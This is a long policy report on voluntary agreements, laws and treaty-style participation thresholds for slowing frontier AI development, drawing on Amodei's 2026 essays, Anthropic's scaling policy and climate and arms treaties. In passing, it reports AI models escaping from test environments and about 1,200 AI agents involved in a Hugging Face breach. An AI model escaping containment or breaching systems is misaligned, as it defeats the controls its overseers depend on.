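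On their own, developers can offer a club's members only research and incident reports. Withholding these from non-members to encourage them to join would make the non-members more dangerous. A developer that doesn't know how its rivals' models escaped from a test environment is more likely to let its own escape, and the members would suffer from that too. Contracts, chips and legal protection don't have this drawback and are probably worth more to a company, but governments control most of them. A club of companies may therefore be able to start without a government but still need one to grow.

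Amodei (2026) thinks the market can supply some of the reward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It works by giving safety innovations away so that rivals copy them, which is nearly the opposite of keeping them for members. It is also his own account of his company's influence. Recruits may well reward a company for publishing better safety tests, but it is much less certain that they would reward it for building weaker models than its rivals.

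### From Chips for Peace to Amodei's three steps

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed an early version of an AI club, with states as members. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting them. The proposal would reward states for joining and penalise them for staying out. The United States and its allies could start such a club without China because they control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

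Amodei's plan of 12 September 2026 starts with a single company. Amodei sets out three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives an outside team the access of an employee, so that the team can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
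2. Democratic coordination: frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Global coordination: the US and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

For the second step, Holland & Knight list three things developers could agree to limit: the computing power used for training, the size and design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model was under control before training it further or releasing it. Each checkpoint is what this report calls a capability threshold. Amodei's outline has no participation threshold.

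Huamani and Chan divide the third step into four levels, in order of difficulty. Governments could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. They could set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, or limit the overall pace of development.

The plan starts with a few willing parties and grows, but it offers newcomers little for joining. Amodei's November essay combines talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". A penalty that stays in place whatever an outsider does may weaken the outsider, but gives it no reason to join. Nordhaus's tariff works because a country can escape it by joining the club.

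Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the essay, but Altman and Musk seem to have had different agreements in mind. Altman said progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring take time and money. He added that OpenAI could act without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption, which is close to the case for starting with a willing few. Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

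Musk's version would leave out much of the danger Amodei was writing about. Holland & Knight report that about 95% of the roughly 1,200 AI agents in July's Hugging Face breach ran on an internal research model. OpenAI was still testing that model, so a rule against releasing it would not have prevented the breach. If the founders can't agree on whether research should slow, they can't write the main duty of the agreement. Two or three companies that do agree could at least propose a text.

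That would be a start on what John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped for in July, which was for labs to design such mechanisms before the government acted. He wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it would help everyone see that everyone else recognised a possible need for coordination. Drafting rules doesn't slow anybody's research, so a company that wants coordination has few commercial reasons to delay drafting them.

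The White House accord of 29 September is the closest example so far of starting with a willing few. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, while Microsoft's chief executive and others attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The only visible benefit of signing is a seat at regular meetings where the signatories will set standards. That seat could become valuable, because the text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company might join to influence rules that it would later have to obey, but this incentive attracts companies that want weaker rules as well as those that want stronger ones.

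### If outsiders keep racing

A small club can slow its members, but outsiders can keep their pace or even speed up. In the six-developer example, suppose each of the two outsiders speeds up enough to cancel the benefit that one member provides. Each of the four members then goes from gaining 2 to losing 4, and the agreement needs a fifth member to be worth having. A threshold that looks safe if outsiders keep their pace may therefore be too low if they speed up.

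Outsiders can catch up without speeding up. If the members are six months ahead and slow to half speed, an outsider at full speed catches up after 12 months, by which time the members have delayed themselves by six. If they slow to a quarter of full speed, the outsider catches up after eight months, and the delay is again six. Members can't delay themselves by more than their lead without falling behind, however they spread out the delay. Amodei accepts this limit for democracies as a group. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

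He proposes widening the lead through chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* If outsiders get much of their progress by copying the members, they will also slow down when the members produce less to copy. It is hard to know from outside how much of their progress comes from copying.

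The same article applies a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In the outcome called "Trust", both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. The article therefore criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. A model with two players and four parameters is a weak basis for policy. But if evidence of danger is what persuades a laggard to slow down, members of a club should share their incident reports with outsiders and reserve some other benefit for themselves.

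Members can also protect themselves by agreeing in advance that their duties lapse if an outsider's models come within a set margin of their own in capability. This would make the agreement much easier for companies to join. But the slowdown would then end just as the outsider was catching up, which may be when the world needs it most.

### Rules that suit the founders

The founding members of an agreement write its first rules, and several critics don't trust AI companies to do that. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, but thinks Amodei believes what he says. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected that the rules should not come from "a small group of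 commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The Trump administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The critics worry that the rules will be too weak to slow the founders and too expensive for anyone else. The accord gives the first worry some support because it specifies no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. On the second, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A club that required similar spending from every member would shut out most small developers.

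A club that wants to grow may be tempted to adopt weak rules. If the six developers adopted rules only a fifth as strict, each would lose 2 and give everyone 0.6. An outsider would then lose a net 1.4 by joining, instead of 7, so a benefit of 1.5 would be enough to bring in all six. But the slowdown would be a fifth as large as if all six had adopted the original rules. Similarly, the regions in Nordhaus's model join readily at a carbon price of $25 a ton and stay out at $100. The number of companies that have joined is therefore a poor measure of success.

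Supporters can reply that weak rules are a start and that members can tighten them later. That is plausible if the members have agreed on a timetable. Without one, each stricter rule needs the consent of members that joined because the rules were lax. The expense is easier to deal with. The rules could exempt any developer whose models fall below a set level of capability, and later members could join on the same terms as the founders. Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules would remain, and the obvious remedy is to give governments or smaller developers a vote on them. Waiting for legislation wouldn't remove the problem, because large companies lobby legislators too.

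Critics also say both that a club would let outsiders catch up and that it would protect the leaders from competition. A voluntary club slows only its members, so outsiders gain on them. The leaders are protected when the rules bind everyone, because that keeps the current order more or less in place. Amodei would prefer to regulate all US frontier companies. In a passage from his September essay quoted by The American Conservative, he calls this the most effective method of pacing because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

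A voluntary club could still gain some time if its members were far enough ahead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, that other companies will struggle to catch them, and that China is too far behind to threaten the West's lead. If he is right, an agreement between the two companies would cover most frontier development for a while, and neither would have to worry much about anyone else. But they would have to be willing to use up some of their lead. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a critic's complaint that Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord.

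## The case against waiting for a threshold: act alone, legislate, or do not slow down

A company that promises to act only if others do may never have to act. Anthropic offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Some critics conclude that a leading company should slow down without conditions, and others that only a law will be enough. Opponents of any slowdown object to both the aim and the terms of a threshold agreement.

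### Setting an example

The best-known argument for acting alone comes from Amodei. In his November essay, he argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers build it. A careful company can improve those odds for the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its practices to compete for recruits, and sometimes for customers and press coverage. This works best for the company in the lead, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

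A company that acts alone gets the safety benefit at once and shows its rivals what the practice costs, whereas a threshold agreement delivers nothing until the last necessary developer signs. But in the six-developer example, a developer that follows the rules alone loses 7. Amodei has to assume that recruits and customers will make each rival that doesn't follow suit lose more than 7.

Anthropic took three such steps in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety research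 is exempt from the wait.

Amodei says no security incident prompted the training delay. Its main purpose was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with progress by January. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that it will make up for some of the delay.

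The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly. The waiting period has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. The table also covers the longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer.

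| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones | 126 days |

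The waits slow progress less than their length suggests, because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from versions of one model with very wide uncertainty, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, the estimated delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. But Anthropic took this step mainly to improve security, so days of delay are a poor measure of its value. If the weights are harder to steal in January than in November, the wait has achieved something even if capabilities arrive on schedule.

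Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The company therefore probably postponed something, though the November announcement was less new than it looked.

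OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to the essay within hours, according to UA.News, by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal hasn't delayed anything yet, and the essay is only days old. Anthropic's older safety policy is a better test of whether rivals will follow, because it has had three years to influence them.

### What became of the promise to pause

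In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included the original promise to pause. The policy sorted safeguards into levels and tied each level to what a model could do. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

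Rivals did copy parts of Anthropic's policy. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies have since added filters like its own against biological weapons. The policy also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that an example can spread, but the measures that spread were ones companies could afford. Anthropic describes the cost of its third level of safeguards, which it activated in May 2025, as reasonable. The spread of these measures is much weaker evidence that rivals would copy a long pause.

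Version 3.0, which dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations alone. Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic gives three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass the quick biology tests, which rules out a strong argument that the risk is low, but does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are out before the results are.
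- The US government had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness.
- The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It says this would have undermined the policy's intent, so it rewrote the policy before reaching those levels. That was more honest than quietly weakening the requirements, but it also meant that Anthropic dropped the promise before it could become hard to keep.

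Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out the company's conditional commitments for three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models. The April version defines these as models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. The July version narrows the second test by excluding cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown with other causes, so that overall progress stays constant.

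| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | As long as needed, until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | As long as needed to do so |
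| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers a close race against careless rivals, the case that most worries people who want a slowdown. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the situation in which Anthropic leads may seldom last long. A single careless competitor also rules out the second situation. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and the November delay shows it sometimes acts without being obliged to. But Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and it revised the text four times between April and July.

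Whether the old promise was unconditional is disputed. In the April version, Anthropic describes the earlier policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and GovAI also reads the first version as a commitment to pause. But the earlier texts contained exceptions. The 2023 version allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote said that if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own. People who think Anthropic broke its word can cite the main promise. Its defenders can cite the footnote as evidence that the reversal was not sudden, but version 3.0 still made a large change because it turned an exception into the general rule.

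The dispute matters less to the argument about acting alone than the fact that Anthropic, the company most publicly committed to setting an example, decided it could not promise to bear the heaviest burdens by itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark, now criticise Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a company that races to the top while racing to superintelligence will encourage others to do both.

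### A law needs no signatures

Amodei does not think setting an example is enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. A law would solve this problem, at least within one country. It would bind companies without their signature, so a holdout could not demand concessions in return for signing, and a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still have to comply.

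California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. They deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains, and do not slow anyone down. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for a system more like the one for aircraft, in which independent experts test each powerful model and the government can block its release. His November essay goes further and proposes five principles for a federal law:

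1. Risk assessments: a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic already does.
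4. A speed limit: for the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing: the agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching safeguards.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

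Much of this machinery doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different bill, proposed by OpenAI, and finds that the bill's threshold definitions, measurement methods and assessor institutions are far less developed than its clause overriding state law. Amodei's fifth principle depends on the same definitions, methods and institutions. Anthropic itself had difficulty telling whether its models had crossed a threshold, which suggests that an agency would struggle too.

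The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to pace AI development today with little preparation. The project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities. An inspector enforcing the cap would mainly have to measure computing power, which is probably easier than judging whether a model is safe. Lifland does support giving the government the power to block models. He expects disputes over its decisions but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public.

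thezvi likes the five principles but doubts that they have teeth. A company that wanted to could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps two documents, one written to comply with California's law and its own scaling policy.

Others want a much stricter law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay. Lifland doubts that anyone will know how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious,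 and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

All these proposals share a problem, which is that a national law may not bind foreign developers. If four of the six developers in the example are American, a US law has the same result as an agreement with four members, with each American developer getting 2 and each foreign one getting 12. If only three are American, the law leaves each of them 1 worse off than they would be without it. Congress might still pass it to protect the public, whose safety the example leaves out. But anyone who wants the US to legislate alone has to assume that foreign developers are too far behind to take over, or that they will slow down too.

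ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to think so. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They copy the outputs of American models, reuse methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes obtain restricted chips. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would remove much of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Amodei's speed limit is a limit of this kind, so it would put the lead at more risk than delaying releases would.

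Passing a law also takes time, and an agreement that needs six signatures might take effect sooner. In his June essay, Amodei warns that AI could go from a toy to a world-changing power in the years Congress may take to pass a bill.

### Leaving the pace alone

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside his own company. The most powerful sceptic is President Donald Trump, who signed an executive order in January 2025 making it US policy to maintain and increase the country's dominance in AI. InfoCom reports that he has since cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, played down wider fears about AI, and warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. He does not oppose every safety measure, since his White House hosted September's voluntary accord.

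Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues more bluntly that nobody can control the pace of frontier development, because China will not take part. Chinese labs released the weights of new flagship models almost every month this year. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, scores 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, and American businesses now depend on Chinese models that can cost a thirtieth as much to run. A US slowdown could therefore drive customers to Chinese companies even if those companies did not gain the technical lead.

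Scores for released models do not show how far ahead the leading labs' internal models are, and 0.6 points on an index cannot be converted into months. More importantly, Hot Air's argument assumes that Chinese developers will go at full speed whatever American ones do. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that, at least for a while, they could not keep up that speed if American developers slowed down, because so much of it comes from following them. Beijing's criticism of Amodei's September essay gives little reason to expect that Chinese developers would choose to slow down.

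If Hot Air is right about China, that is a good argument against slowing down alone and against a purely American law, but a much weaker one against a participation threshold. An agreement that needed the leading Chinese developers to sign would not take effect without them, so if they refused, American companies would have lost nothing by signing. People worried about China therefore have little to fear from a threshold, provided that it covers Chinese developers and that somebody can check whether they comply.

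The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer, because it applies even if every developer slows down. Amodei himself cites AI's great benefits as one reason not to stop altogether. In his June essay, he expects AI to produce treatments for diseases that have never had any. A new drug already takes seven or eight years to get through regulators. A four-month slowdown at the start would delay every later treatment by about four months, and some patients would die in that time.

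Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a one-year slowdown forgoes exactly one year of AI's benefits and lowers by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would end them permanently. The slowdown is then worthwhile if the benefits would otherwise last more than 100 years. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, they would have to last more than 1,000 years. This calculation leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill, and counting them would strengthen the case for slowing down. It also values a benefit in the distant future as highly as one today, which a patient who needs a drug next year may not accept. An opponent who thinks the danger is tiny, or that a slowdown would do little to reduce it, can reasonably reject any agreement, however many others have signed.

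thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. If Amodei answered yes, his main objection to a pause would be that rivals would not join, and a threshold would meet it. If he answered no, the benefits would be his real reason, or his belief that developers can build AI safely without stopping.

Newcomers complain instead about rivals at home. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, shares the worry that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. He adds that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This argument assumes that the leaders would use a slowdown to keep smaller rivals from catching up.

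Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or mostly on frontier companies. But Hot Air reports that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the level in California's and New York's laws. That lower level would cover more of the companies Le Pogam worries about. A voluntary agreement would not bind a start-up that refused to sign, though it could still hurt that start-up if governments or large customers required membership.

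## Where to set the threshold: the record of treaties

An agreement may never take effect if drafters set the participation threshold too high, but if they set it too low, it may take effect without the parties that matter and leave its members worse off. Governments have written such thresholds into treaties for decades, with very mixed results. The Paris climate agreement took effect in less than 11 months, while the nuclear test ban treaty still has not taken effect after 30 years.

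### Counts, shares and named parties

The simplest threshold is a count, such as 60 states. A weighted threshold counts larger parties for more, for example by their emissions or shipping tonnage. Some treaties name the states that must join, and many combine two of these rules. Most treaties count a state towards the threshold only when it ratifies, not when it signs. Ratifying means formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in the state's parliament.

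| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Ballast water | 30 states with 35% of world shipping tonnage | February 2004 | September 2017 |
| Ship recycling | 15 states with 40% of tonnage and enough recycling capacity | May 2009 | June 2025 |
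| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 states | June 2023 | January 2026 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five signatories, including three member states | May 2024 | Not yet |

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, needed 60 states to join before it could take effect, and a landlocked state counted as much as one with a huge fishing fleet. This made 60 easier to reach but did not ensure that the states with the largest fleets would be among them. The treaty also does not count the European Union in addition to its member states. Developers would need a similar rule for subsidiaries, or Google and Google DeepMind could count as two signatories.

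### How Russia got a veto

The Kyoto Protocol, which required industrialised countries to limit their emissions, could take effect only once countries that had produced 55% of the emissions that counted had joined. The United States had produced 36.1% and Russia 17.4%, so at first neither could block the treaty alone. After the US pulled out in March 2001, the other countries had 63.9% between them but only 46.5% without Russia, so Russia could block it alone.

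The American exit from the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a veto over whether it took effect, and Russia used the veto to win concessions. Later in 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests, from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the EU agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November. It might have joined for fewer concessions, since its emissions had collapsed after 1990 and the protocol let it sell the unused allowance, but the American exit had also removed the biggest likely buyer.

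Drafters therefore have to check that no single party holds a veto at the start, and that none would gain one if the largest party refused to join.

The Paris Agreement used the same two thresholds but counted the whole world's emissions. China had about 20% and the US about 18%, so the two together couldn't have blocked it. That helped it take effect, but its terms probably mattered more. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so ratifying was easy. The US has since left twice, but the agreement has stayed in force because it has no suspension clause.

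### Sixteen years for ship recycling

Ships take on ballast water in one port and release it in another, along with whatever lives in it. The 2004 ballast water convention requires them to treat the water first, which can cost a shipowner a million dollars or more per vessel. To take effect, the convention needed at least 30 states with a combined 35% of the world's merchant tonnage, and it had enough states years before it had enough tonnage. In late 2015, a run of ratifications brought the share so close to 35% that the International Maritime Organization had to check the fleet figures to tell whether the threshold had been met. The share was just short, and Finland's ratification in September 2016 raised it above 35%.

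A ship's tonnage counts toward the state where it is registered, and owners can choose that state. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than a third of the world's fleet. A few states with little shipping industry of their own could therefore decide when the rules took effect for everybody else.

The ship recycling convention added a third condition: its members' shipbreaking yards had to have handled a yearly volume equal to at least 3% of the members' combined fleets. This made sense because rules for recycling ships are of little use without the countries that recycle them. But whenever a country with a large registry joined, the required recycling volume rose. The convention met all its conditions only when Liberia and Bangladesh, a major shipbreaking country, joined on the same day in June 2023. Its terms then required a further two-year wait before it took effect.

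Each extra condition makes the agreement more likely to cover the right parties, but it also lets another group delay it. A developer agreement that required a minimum number of companies, a minimum share of compute and the support of the main chip suppliers would have the same problem.

### Forty-four names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. All 44 had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiating conference. More than 170 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 are not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and India had objected to being on the list. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify.

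Naming the parties that must ratify guarantees that nobody important is missing, but it also gives each of them a veto, including any that never wanted the agreement. The states that have ratified can meet to encourage the others, but they can't remove a name from the list.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even before taking effect. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. So states can restrain themselves before a treaty takes effect, but they have other reasons not to test, so it's hard to know how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. The holdouts also get most of the benefit without being bound, which gives them less reason to ratify.

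### A low threshold that nobody has met

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit the pace of AI development. Its threshold is very low: it needs only five ratifications to take effect, at least three from member states.

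In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The convention needs four more parties to take effect, and three must be Council member states, because the EU isn't one. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention couldn't take effect before April 2027, because it requires a wait of at least three months.

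The convention would have met its threshold on the first day if signatures had counted, since ten parties, seven of them member states, signed on 5 September 2024. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which draws on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, explains that governments sign without ratifying partly because signing lets them present themselves as supporters of human rights in AI without yet changing their laws. Ratifying may require a vote in parliament, and governments may also be wary of the conference of members that would start interpreting the rules. A signature still has some legal effect, since international law forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify.

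The delay is not unusual for the Council. Its 1981 data protection convention also needed five ratifications and took more than four and a half years to enter into force. But that is a very long time in AI. A developer agreement would have to state whether a chief executive's signature counts toward the threshold, or only a binding decision by the company's board. A board decision is worth much more, but the signatures on the AI convention suggest that it would be much harder to get.

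### What economists recommend

In *Creating a Good Atmosphere* (1993), Black, Levi and de Meza studied minimum participation requirements for a climate treaty when countries don't know how much the others value cutting emissions. A higher minimum makes each country's participation more likely to be decisive, which discourages free riding. It also makes the treaty more likely to fail, because some countries may not value it enough to join.

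The example of the six equal developers illustrates the trade-off. Each loses 10 by following the rules and gives each of the six a benefit of 3. The table shows the expected total gain for all six, assuming that each is willing to sign with some probability, independently of the others, and that exactly enough willing developers sign to meet the threshold.

| Chance that each developer is willing | Threshold of four | Threshold of five | Threshold of six |
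|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
| 95% | 31.9 | 38.7 | 35.3 |
| 99% | 32.0 | 39.9 | 45.2 |

Requiring all six companies to sign is best only if refusals are very unlikely. If each company has an 80% chance of being willing, all six will be willing only about a quarter of the time, and a threshold of four does more than twice as well. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but 99% looks far too high because several of the leading companies disagree about whether research should slow at all.

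An agreement enforces itself if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that such an agreement can attract many members only when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve separately.

If the danger is greater, so that each developer that follows the rules gives everyone a benefit of 6 instead of 3, two members are enough to make the agreement worthwhile. Each of the two gets 2, and each of the four outsiders gets 12. The total is 52, a third of the 156 they would get if all six joined. With a benefit of 3, an agreement of four achieves 32 out of a possible 48, or two-thirds. The greater danger makes a smaller agreement viable, which lets more developers free ride.

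Requiring all six developers to sign solves this only if five of them would really let the agreement fail when the sixth refuses. In the original example, the five could each gain 5 by going ahead without the sixth, instead of getting nothing. The sixth may therefore refuse, expecting them to rewrite the agreement with a threshold of five, which would leave it with 15. The more dangerous AI seems to the five, the harder it would be for them to let the agreement fail.

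Drafters could make the agreement hard to rewrite, for instance by fixing an expiry date and barring a new text for some months afterwards. But that would also prevent the five from slowing down together when they still wanted to, which is a lot to give up to make a threat believable.

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model countries that first set the threshold, then decide whether to join, and finally choose their emissions. The countries choose a threshold that lets the treaty start with only some of them bound by it. The model explains why countries that don't intend to join still vote for a threshold. A developer sure of staying outside would get 15 with a threshold of five, 12 with a threshold of four and nothing if the agreement never started. A developer that didn't know whether it would be inside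 or outside would prefer six, which guarantees it 8, to five or four, which would give it 6.7 and 5.3 on average. It would therefore help to settle the threshold early, before developers know which of them could hold out.

### What groups choose in experiments

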